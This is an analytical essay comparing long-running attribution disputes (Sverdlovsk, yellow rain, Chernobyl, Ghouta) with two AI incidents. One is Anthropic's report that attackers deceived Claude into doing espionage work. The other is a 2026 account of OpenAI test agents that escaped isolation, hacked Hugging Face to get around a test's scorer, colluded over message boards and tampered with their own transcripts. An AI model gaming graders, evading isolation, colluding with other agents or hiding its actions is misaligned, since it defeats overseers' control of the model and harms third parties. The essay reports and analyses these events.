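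Anthropic's most striking claim was that the AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion campaign. It based the estimate on the number, speed and pattern of requests to Claude. The full report includes two examples of how the work was divided. In the first, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. The human share of the time would therefore be somewhere between

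2 ÷ (2 + 240) ≈ 1% and 10 ÷ (10 + 60) ≈ 14%

The second example gives almost the same range. But these figures are shares of time, and people had chosen the targets and built the software that split each attack into tasks. Two readers could accept every entry in Anthropic's logs and still disagree about whether the AI did nearly everything, judging by hours, or people did most of the work, judging by difficult decisions.

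Anthropic also overstated the speed of the attack at first. On 14 November it corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The true figure was thousands of requests at the peak, often several per second. That is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so software must have been sending them. But an ordinary program can send requests at that rate, so the speed doesn't show how much the model was deciding for itself.

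Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. It reported that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so a claim by Claude to have broken into a network would be poor evidence on its own. Anthropic said it had confirmed the successful intrusions but did not say how.

The victims could have checked Anthropic's claims against their own records. Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations where appropriate and shared information with the authorities, but it named no victim and cited no government that agreed with the attribution. Outsiders had only the accuser's evidence, much as in the first months of the yellow rain dispute, and confirmation would have to come from someone with separate records.

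### What the critics and the Chinese government said

Security researchers complained most that the report lacked "indicators of compromise", the traces that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont made this criticism, and another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed the whole report as a marketing stunt. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* described the report as "90% Flex 10% Value".

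Anthropic said that the attackers had relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, so there may have been little distinctive software to describe. But it had presumably seen other traces, such as account details or internet addresses. It might have had good reasons to keep some of these private, especially if the authorities were still investigating. Without them, though, outsiders could not check the charge.

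Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the AI's role. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quotes him telling Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". Anthropic said the attackers did this by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work. Tentler's experience of models refusing requests is some evidence against a smooth, nearly automatic operation, but weaker evidence against the one Anthropic described, in which a well-funded team spent time getting around the refusals and the model still made many mistakes.

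Anthropic partly agreed with its critics. Both the company and outside experts said that effective attacks of this kind still needed skilled people, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. That is consistent with the estimate that people did 10–20% of the work, but less consistent with the summary's description of an attack "without substantial human intervention". James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute told the New York Times that automation was increasing but people still directed key parts of the operation. Murray argued in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that defenders should prepare for AI-enabled attacks whatever the details of this one.

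Some critics thought Anthropic had a political motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the US senator Chris Murphy that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic did have an interest in showing that its models were powerful and that AI needed rules, but it also had an interest in not publicizing that spies had used its product. Neither interest is evidence of whether its account was accurate.

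Asked about the charge the day after publication, the Chinese spokesman Lin Jian said that he wasn't familiar with the specifics, called such charges "groundless accusations" and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025). He could have given this answer whether or not a Chinese agency had run the operation, so it is little evidence either way. Soviet officials in 1980 had at least offered a rival explanation of the Sverdlovsk deaths that investigators could eventually test, but Lin offered none. He was right, though, that Anthropic had published no evidence of who the attackers were.

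Most of these objections did not dispute that the event happened. The security researchers questioned how much the AI had done and how useful the report was to defenders, while the Chinese government rejected the attribution. Anthropic's logs could do much to settle how much the AI had done, but they might be far less useful for identifying the attackers, because an account's activity can show what someone did without showing who employed them.

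### How OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off. Agents that should have been isolated from one another and from the internet began cooperating and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets.

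| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

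When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents had carried out the attack on its systems but not whose model they ran on. It had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reported the breach to law enforcement. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. Without such a model, it would have taken much longer to make sense of the log.

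OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. When OpenAI received its own alert two days later, its staff did not connect it to the breach. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had left behind, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of these credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, wrote that his favourite detail of the story was that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be cancelled.

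The two companies had collected their records separately, and such a match would have been extremely unlikely if the agents had not been involved in the breach. The match settled the question of responsibility within a day. It would also have made a denial risky, because Hugging Face had its own evidence pointing to OpenAI. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have come forward without that pressure, but it went on to disclose earlier episodes that Hugging Face probably could not have discovered, which suggests that fear of exposure wasn't its only reason.

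OpenAI had some of the evidence well before the attack. By 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI took a compromised server offline, and two days later it resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't recognised the significance of the agents' messages. Axios reported these failures under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company wasn't denying anything at that stage, since the people who could have stopped the tests had not connected the evidence.

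### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited two organisations to study the agents' behaviour: METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The investigators agreed on 29 July to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and worked at the company's offices for a total of six days.

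The inquiry was originally meant to last two days. The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, or records of what individual agents had done, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they found gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents had written as they worked, and 1.2 million entries from the message board that the agents had improvised. Each return visit substantially changed the investigators' understanding, so stopping after the planned two days would have produced a considerably worse account.

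OpenAI still controlled the terms of the investigation, including its dates. The investigation concentrated on 7–13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow period. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research model, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

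OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report and commented on its emphasis and tone. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from cuts they pointed out. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to an OpenAI model. They hadn't seen OpenAI's own report before it came out the same day as theirs.

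The investigators had free access to the transcripts but couldn't read them all in six days, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the analysis. Sol made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was studying. They found no instance of it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

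The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. They had disguised their actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, though more skilful ones would have been harder to spot. Hugging Face's separate log makes it very unlikely that the tampering distorted the basic account of the attack. But that log couldn't record the agents' reasoning, so conclusions about motive depend much more on the evidence OpenAI supplied.

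Wijk and colleagues thanked OpenAI's staff and called the arrangement an excellent precedent. In a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that OpenAI had demanded "extremely restrictive terms" and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Both views are reasonable. OpenAI gave outsiders far more information than Anthropic had published about GTG-1002, but it decided which questions they could answer.

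### What the agents were trying to do

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test and were "hyperfocused" on solving it. Fortune (2026) repeated this account a week later and suggested that the models may not have seen this as cheating.

The outside investigators disagreed on both points. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, and a few questioned whether it was ethical, although this rarely stopped them. Most also seemed to go into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Many ExploitGym tasks (30–40%, according to its creators) are impossible to solve in the intended way. The agents had found another way to generate correct answers, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained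 improperly.

The agents wrongly believed that the scorer read transcripts, and the attack was an attempt to get around that check. OpenAI's version did not read them, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

The evidence for this motive is good but not conclusive. The investigators had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and it found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Most were evidently interested in both, so these totals give little reason to prefer either explanation. When Sol picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI's report of the same day still described the agents as looking for material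 that would help them solve their tasks.

The difference matters for prevention. If agents are only looking for the answers, a developer can store the answers more securely. That helps much less if the agents are trying to deceive whatever is grading them, because they could target the next grader too.

It is still unclear why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while agents were already using unauthorised message boards. One researcher told the investigators that training in collaboration might explain why agents followed one another's requests. That is plausible, but the investigators' inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

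According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

By 26 August OpenAI itself no longer explained the breach in purely technical terms. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop reported that OpenAI had concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend) as of security.

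### A bad test, a user's orders or the model's own tendency

Other developers have had similar incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google have also acknowledged breaches during tests. A case involving a portal of Services Australia, which pays the country's welfare benefits, dates from June 2026 but became public only in September. Hugging Face's users, by comparison, learned of the July breach three days after it ended and of OpenAI's part in it five days later.

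When an AI agent attacks a real organisation, its developer can blame a mistake in setting up the test, a user's instructions, or a tendency in the model. If the test was at fault, the developer can fix it without changing the product. If a user gave criminal orders, that user takes much of the blame. But if the model tends to behave this way, it may do so again for any customer who gives it a hard enough task.

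More than one explanation can be true. In the GTG-1002 case, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so their instructions explain most of what happened. But Claude did the work, and Anthropic's safeguards didn't prevent it. A "misconfigured" test explains how a model could reach a real company, but not why it attacked. The model might have mistaken the company for part of the exercise, or it might have had reason to know the company was real. Only the model's records from the time could help show which.

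OpenAI's test clearly contributed to the incident by giving agents impossible tasks, weak isolation and reduced safeguards. Human instructions are a poor explanation for the agents' behavior, because the task instructions specified one method and stated that others would fail. Some agents did follow requests from other agents, and Sol identified this among the motives of 25 of the 100 agents whose reasoning it classified.

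There is also evidence that the models were inclined to take part in the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in, and the investigators describe only one that declined altogether. But these agents were a largely self-selected group. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 used the board in the whole period, which would be 6% if there were 20,000. Those that found the board often had impossible tasks and had already started looking for ways to cheat.

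Comparing the two models presents the same difficulty. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model and 5% on Sol. An agent running on the internal model would have been 19 times as likely to take part if OpenAI had launched equal numbers of each, but no more likely if it had launched 19 times as many of the internal model. Telling a bad test from a bad tendency would require knowing how many agents of each kind started with the same sort of task and what the rest of them did.

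### Political responses

Politicians commented on the GTG-1002 report within days, including in the exchange between Murphy and LeCun. Doubts about the report gave opponents of regulation an argument, but nothing indicates that those doubts delayed a measure that was otherwise ready to pass. China's denial had little practical effect on what Anthropic could do. The company had already banned the accounts and changed its detection systems, and it didn't need anyone else to accept its version of events to do either.

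OpenAI also acted before all the facts were known. It blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, a month before the two reports came out. Like the Soviet engineers who modified their reactors after Chernobyl, OpenAI already knew enough to start immediate repairs.

Governments acted more slowly. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reported that OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules the same week. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, later confirmed an investigation of several AI companies. The investigation had reportedly begun before OpenAI admitted its part in the breach.

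On 29 September, 70 days after that admission, President Donald Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The accord followed a run of incidents and warnings from the industry, so the Hugging Face breach was at most one of its causes.

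Disputes over the facts don't seem to have delayed binding rules. By September no one important denied that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself was asking for regulation. Trump opposed restrictions in principle, and had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The unanswered questions about training could matter more if legislators try to write detailed rules, because requiring better-isolated tests and regulating how companies train their models would address different causes.

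## Why some disputes last and what they cost

OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face ten days after it began, but it took thirteen years for a Russian president to blame the military for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the people who needed convincing could examine the evidence for themselves. A long dispute can outlast the public's interest in doing anything about the disaster, but a quick verdict can also do harm if it is wrong.

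### How long each dispute lasted

The table gives the time since each event in brackets. For yellow rain, the count starts with Alexander Haig's speech, because the question there is how long the accusation lasted after its evidence had failed. Evidence counts as "decisive" if it convinced most informed people with no stake in the answer, so some dates are a matter of judgement.

| Case | Event | First public report | First denial | Decisive evidence | Admission | First binding measure |
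|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sverdlovsk | 2 April 1979 | January 1980 (9 months) | 20 March 1980 (almost a year) | March 1993 and November 1994 (14 and 15½ years) | 27 May 1992 (13 years) | None |
| Yellow rain | Charge made 13 September 1981 | October 1976 (5 years before the charge) | 1979–80 (before the charge) | Against the charge: April 1983 to May 1986 (19 months to 4 years 8 months) | Charge not withdrawn | None |
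| Chernobyl | 26 April 1986 | 28 April (2 days) | 28 April (2 days) | 28 April (2 days) | 28 April (under 3 days) | 26 September 1986 (5 months), in force a month later |
| Ghouta | 21 August 2013 | Same day | Same day | 16 September (26 days), on the weapon only | None | 27 September (37 days) |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | 31 December 2019 (weeks) | Early 2020 | None | None | China's wildlife ban, February 2020 (2–3 months); no treaty in force |
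| GTG-1002 | Detected mid-September 2025 | 13 November 2025 (2 months) | 14 November 2025 (2 months) | None public | None | None |
| Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July (5 days) | None | 20 July (9 days) | 21 July (10 days) | None |

The first report listed for Sverdlovsk named the right city. For yellow rain, Meselson and Robinson note that Thai newspapers reported poison attacks as early as October 1976. The evidence for that charge was gradually discredited between April 1983, when the bee explanation appeared, and May 1986, when Britain disclosed that Porton Down had found no toxins.

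An admission seems neither necessary nor sufficient for a new rule. Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons without admitting it had used any, while Russia's admission about Sverdlovsk led to no binding measure.

### Why denial can pay

A government that has caused a disaster can admit it now or risk someone proving it later. Suppose that admission costs C, that exposure after a denial costs a larger amount D, and that the probability of exposure is p. Denial is then the cheaper choice whenever

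p × D < C

If exposure would do a government three times as much harm as admission (an invented figure), denial does less harm on average as long as the chance of exposure is below one in three. After Swedish instruments had detected the fallout from Chernobyl, exposure was almost certain, so the Soviet government had little to gain by denying the accident. In Sverdlovsk, exposure was unlikely because the KGB had the records, and admission would have been very damaging because it would have pointed to a possible treaty violation.

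The people who deny a disaster may also be gone by the time the truth comes out. Boris Yeltsin said in 1992 that Yuri Andropov and Dmitri Ustinov had both known the military was to blame. By then, both men had been dead for more than seven years. Yeltsin could admit the leak with little harm to himself because he was blaming a government that no longer existed.

Deception is even less risky for a government that controls the territory. Barry Erlick, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who believed the yellow rain charge, told Tucker that the Soviet Union had taken only a "nominal risk" because it could block the United Nations investigation. He was probably wrong about the toxins, but his reasoning would apply to any government that can keep inspectors out.

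Accusers have similar incentives. A government that withdraws a charge faces immediate embarrassment and doubts about its other claims, but few people will notice if it simply stops mentioning the charge. That may be why Washington stopped pressing the yellow rain charge without retracting it, although several of the analysts involved also went on believing it.

The risk a company takes by denying a failure depends on who else has records. Hugging Face's log made a denial by OpenAI risky. A company that holds the only evidence of a failure is closer to the position of the Soviet government in 1979.

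### What keeps a dispute going

Government control of the sites and records was the main obstacle to investigators in Sverdlovsk, Laos and Wuhan. Such control protects a guilty government, but it can also hurt an innocent one. If Laos had used no toxins, admitting the UN investigators might have helped to clear it. It refused, perhaps because it had other things to hide, such as its ordinary military campaign against the Hmong, and outsiders were left guessing.

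A plausible innocent explanation gives honest people a reason to doubt the charge. The Soviet government's claim that contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak worked well because anthrax was present in the region's livestock. An implausible explanation can make even a largely false charge look more credible, as happened when Soviet scientists blamed the toxins in Southeast Asia on American herbicides and windblown mould. Other scientists called the theory far-fetched, and it increased suspicion of Moscow, according to Tucker.

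Errors in early reports help the accused, who can refute the error and ignore the rest. In 1998 a Russian general was still ridiculing the rumour of an explosion at Sverdlovsk. Officials who make accusations also make mistakes. In 1981 Richard Burt of the State Department told Congress that a refugee had spilled a water sample of yellow rain on himself and reached Thailand "gravely ill". Tucker recounts that Burt distanced himself from the story after Matthew Meselson pointed out that the toxin would have had to be enormously concentrated. Anthropic made a much smaller mistake about the speed of the GTG-1002 attack and corrected it the day after publication, so its critics had less to use against it.

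New evidence can fail to settle a dispute because both sides can explain it. Reports of lethal yellow rain attacks fell sharply in 1983. Reagan administration officials said the Soviet Union had stopped the attacks under American pressure. Critics said the reports had depended on uncritical interviewers, so better questioning would reduce their number. The decline was about equally likely under either account, so it gave people little reason to change their minds.

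People also discount a charge when they know the accuser wants it to be true. According to Tucker, officials with a strong political stake in the outcome directed the yellow rain investigation. In a 1994 assessment, three US Army scientists called the investigation "a prime example of how not to conduct an investigation" and said that officials had released the charge early for political effect. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA division chief, told the Senate in 1991 that the agency had supplied misleading intelligence on the subject. None of this shows that the charge was false. But if officials would have made it whether or not it was true, we can learn nothing from the fact that they made it and must judge it by the evidence behind it.

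Allies could have provided a check, since fourteen countries made their own inquiries into yellow rain. Only Canada, Britain and France publicly endorsed the charge, and Australia openly doubted it. Most of the others kept their findings quiet, partly because of the Reagan administration's confrontational stance towards Moscow and partly because they feared damaging arms control. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how little support the charge had among governments that had investigated it.

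### Evidence the accuser can't publish

An intelligence agency may know that another state has broken a treaty but be unable to say how it knows. Publishing a satellite image or an intercepted message shows the accused state what the agency can see or hear, and that state may then take precautions. Without such evidence, other governments have to take the agency's word. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that this problem often deters states from revealing violations. They propose that an international organisation with secure procedures can receive the intelligence, analyse it and act on it without releasing it widely.

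A government can sometimes publish one source and protect another. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American ambassador to the UN displayed photographs from U-2 spy planes. The public learned only later that the American and British governments had also relied on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence, as War on the Rocks recounts. The photographs were persuasive on their own because they showed the missile sites. Satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks at Sverdlovsk would have been much weaker evidence, because officials might have responded similarly to a natural outbreak.

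Secrecy can protect poor evidence as well as good evidence. American officials said they had compelling secret intelligence on yellow rain, and the 1986 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute replied that it would be wrong to pay such statements any attention. That rule is sensible for deciding whether a state has broken international law, but it goes too far as a guide to what is true, because governments sometimes do have good secret evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik's account of the Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, was secret at first and largely correct.

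Publishing part of the evidence can mislead too. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the CIA's public paper of October 2002 on Iraqi weapons with declassified parts of the secret estimate behind it. Some changes presumably protected sources, but others made the intelligence agencies look more confident and united than they were. Members of Congress had these documents to help them decide whether to go to war. When an agency removes sensitive details, readers can't easily tell whether it has also removed doubts.

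The British House of Commons faced this problem in its debate of 29 August 2013, after the attack on Ghouta. Julian Lewis, a Conservative member, said the Joint Intelligence Committee had "a limited but growing body of intelligence" that the Syrian government was responsible, but was baffled about why it would have used chemical weapons. He accepted that the prime minister couldn't show this intelligence to the whole House. According to *Foreign Affairs*, a record on his own website (Lewis, 2013), he asked whether the parliamentary committee with top-secret clearance could see it, since its members were themselves divided over military action. His suggestion resembles Carnegie and Carson's, but with a small trusted group in place of an international organisation.

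Carnegie and Carson's solution needs an organisation that can keep secrets and check what it receives. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, considers shared intelligence critical to verifying arms control agreements, but sharing it creates risks for both inspectors and intelligence agencies. One likely risk is that inspectors who depend on a rival's spies will look partisan to the accused country. But the Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* points out that many countries can't monitor treaties themselves and must rely on international organisations. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such organisation. In 1980 the United States could tell the public, tell its allies in private or confront Moscow, but none of these would have given a sceptical third country anything to check.

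Governments may also keep quiet about violations to protect the rule being broken. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that publicizing violations can weaken an international rule by showing how often states break it and by making the violations seem more threatening to others. The private approach to Mikhail Gorbachev about Pasechnik's information fits that argument, though it may simply have been the one most likely to get visitors into the laboratories.

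*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, extends the argument to commercially sensitive information. AI companies have both reasons for secrecy, and either could explain why Anthropic withheld technical traces of GTG-1002.

### What brings a dispute to an end

Disputes end soonest when others can get the evidence without the accused party's cooperation. Caesium from Chernobyl could be detected outside the Soviet Union, and Hugging Face could read its own log without OpenAI's permission. An accused party can do little about such evidence, and it can't easily tell how much the other side knows.

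Independent access can also settle a dispute if the evidence survives. At Ghouta, inspectors worked for four days and established what the weapon was. Meselson's team reached Sverdlovsk in June 1992, thirteen years after the outbreak, and within 29 months had published a map that pointed to the source. A long dispute therefore doesn't prove that the question was hard. But evidence can disappear while investigators wait, and Meselson's team was lucky that two pathologists had kept tissue from the autopsies.

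A change of government can open the records because new leaders have less reason to protect old secrets. It helped in Russia, although officials went on disputing the Sverdlovsk leak for years. The fall of the Syrian government may also let investigators learn more about its chemical weapons. Changes of government have helped less on the accuser's side, where later American administrations didn't retract the yellow rain charge. A new government gains by exposing a predecessor's crime, but seems to gain much less by admitting that its own country wrongly accused another.

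### How much attention is left

Suppose that public attention to a disaster halves every h months. The share left after t months is then

A(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Nobody has measured h for these cases, so the values below are assumptions. The times correspond to the inspectors' report on Ghouta, the Chernobyl conventions, the bee explanation of yellow rain (counted from Haig's speech) and Yeltsin's statement.

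| Time since the event or charge | h = 1 month | h = 6 months | h = 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 days | 55% | 91% | 98% |
| 5 months | 3% | 56% | 87% |
| 19 months | Almost none | 11% | 58% |
| 13 years | Almost none | Almost none | 1% |

Under any of these assumptions, public attention has almost entirely faded by the time confirmation comes after 13 years. In the third row, if h was six months, attention had fallen to about a ninth of its level at the time of the accusation when the bee explanation arrived. Many people who heard the accusation would therefore have missed the correction.

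Real attention decays less smoothly than this. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) finds that it falls exponentially at first, then switches about 10 or 11 days after the peak to a power law, which falls much more slowly in the long run. If attention fell in proportion to 1/t from the tenth day, where t is the time since the peak (an exponent chosen for simplicity), about 0.2% of the day-ten level would remain after 13 years. Halving every six months would leave about one part in 67 million. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) describes another model that adds two exponentials, a fast one for what people pass on in conversation and a slow one for what they record. These models suggest that a few people will remember an old dispute for longer than the simple formula implies.

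New events can also revive attention. American interest in the Zika virus peaked twice in 2016, first when health authorities raised the alarm in February and again during the Rio Olympics in August, according to *The impact of news exposure on collective attention in the United States*. The two-phase study also found a rise around the first anniversary of events. New evidence might do the same for a disputed disaster, because it gives newsrooms new angles and sources. Coverage declines as these run out, according to *A topic among others*, a study based on interviews with Finnish journalists. By the time of Yeltsin's statement, though, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and news of its biological weapons had to compete with many other revelations for coverage.

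The formula describes public attention, but treaties are mostly the work of officials whose job is to keep following the issue. If h was only a month, governments adopted the Chernobyl conventions when just 3% of the original interest remained. Falling attention is probably a greater obstacle when a government doesn't want to act and needs public pressure.

### What the two errors cost

Governments can fail to believe a true charge, or they can press a doubtful one. Let M be the cost of ignoring a true charge and F the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is then worthwhile if the probability that the charge is true exceeds

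p* = F ÷ (F + M)

If a government is only demanding an inspection, a mistake does little harm. With F = 1 and M = 9 (invented units), it should act on a probability of 10%. If it is considering a missile strike, the figures might be reversed, in which case it should wait for 90%. Tucker proposes something similar in legal terms. He thinks a preponderance of evidence may be enough to justify a statement of concern or an inspection, but that punishment should require something close to the standard of a criminal trial.

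Disbelief probably did less harm at Sverdlovsk than one might expect. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1992 that some American allies and independent experts had criticised the original US charge as based on thin evidence. Moscow would have faced more pressure if they had accepted it. But the US government believed the charge and still couldn't get anyone into Compound 19, and Soviet leaders might have resisted a larger group of accusers just as firmly.

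The Sverdlovsk dispute also harmed people who had no part in the diplomacy. Families of the dead waited until 1992 for a law promising better pensions. Doctors elsewhere lacked good evidence that people can fall ill up to six weeks after inhaling anthrax spores. This possible delay affects how long an exposed person should take antibiotics.

By pressing the yellow rain charge, the United States weakened the case over Sverdlovsk and may have drawn attention away from the conventional bombardment of the Hmong, which was well documented. But the charge also helped create the Secretary-General's Mechanism, and public pressure might have saved lives if the attacks had been real. The harm was limited because the United States took no military action based on the charge.

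On 20 August 1998, after terrorists had bombed two American embassies in Africa, the Clinton administration fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. It said the factory had produced the nerve agent VX for Osama bin Laden's organisation. According to Tucker, the public evidence was one soil sample, secretly collected near the plant, that contained EMPTA, an ingredient of VX. No laboratory in a neutral country had confirmed the result, and nobody had analysed control samples to rule out a contaminant such as a pesticide residue. The strike drew widespread criticism and a lawsuit from the factory's owner.

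The invasion of Iraq in 2003 did far more harm, and investigators afterwards found none of the weapons stockpiles that the American and British governments had described. These cases suggest that the worst error is to use force on a doubtful charge. Disbelieving a true charge can be as bad if it allows an attack that governments could have prevented, but there is no sign that this happened after Sverdlovsk.

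### Did yellow rain make later charges harder to believe?

Meselson and Robinson warn that investigations like the one into yellow rain endanger the credibility of later inquiries into attacks that may really have happened. Their warning is plausible, but they give no example.

The yellow rain charge could have done only limited damage to the case over Sverdlovsk, because Soviet officials had denied the leak and Zhores Medvedev had published his doubts about American claims more than a year before Haig's speech. The charge may have made some people, perhaps including Meselson, more sceptical later in the decade.

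In the next major chemical weapons case, Iran accused Iraq in the 1980s, and UN specialists confirmed the attacks within two weeks of setting out. The failure of the yellow rain evidence evidently didn't prevent governments from accepting a well-supported finding, though this one came from UN specialists rather than the US government. The doubts about Al-Shifa are weak evidence that yellow rain damaged US credibility, because a single unconfirmed soil sample would have been unpersuasive in any case.

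Iraq and Syria provide better evidence that one failed accusation can damage another. According to Parallel Parliament's *Syria and the Use of Chemical Weapons* (2013), David Cameron, the British prime minister, asked the Commons eight days after the Ghouta attack to condemn the use of chemical weapons "by the Assad regime" and to accept that a response might require military action. UN inspectors were still collecting samples. HuffPost reported that he acknowledged "deep public cynicism" and said the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion. The motion failed by 285 votes to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). It would have passed if seven members had changed sides, so even a small effect of distrust could have changed the result.

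Cameron had a reason to blame the Iraq war, because a Labour government had taken Britain into it and Labour was now opposing him. Members could also have objected to a new war for other reasons. London (2013), a contributor to the left-wing blog Left Foot Forward, pointed out that Parliament had overwhelmingly supported military action in Libya in 2011, also after Iraq. But the case for action in Libya didn't depend on secret intelligence about who had used a banned weapon. If members had learned from Iraq to distrust that kind of claim, we would expect them to approve action in Libya and hesitate over Syria. A comparison of only two votes is suggestive at best, and it isn't direct evidence about yellow rain.

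### Other explanations for the long disputes

Hostility between governments probably makes every dispute harder to resolve without determining how long it lasts. The Cold War gave each side a reason to distrust the other over Sverdlovsk and yellow rain, but it was still going on in April 1986, when the Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident in under three days. The origin of COVID-19 has been disputed for years, long after the Cold War ended, although relations between the United States and China have also been hostile.

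A stronger rival explanation is that biological incidents are hard to investigate. Sverdlovsk, yellow rain and COVID-19 all involved germs or natural toxins, while the disputes that ended quickly involved radiation, a nerve agent and computer records. Natural outbreaks are common, and a germ rarely carries clear evidence of where it came from. Even full access doesn't guarantee a quick answer. The FBI could search American laboratories after the anthrax letters of 2001, yet it took almost seven years to name a suspect. But the 1957 explosion at the Mayak nuclear plant involved radiation, and the Soviet Union didn't acknowledge it for 32 years, because the significant fallout stayed inside the country. Biological incidents may be hard to investigate partly because the evidence usually stays close to the source.

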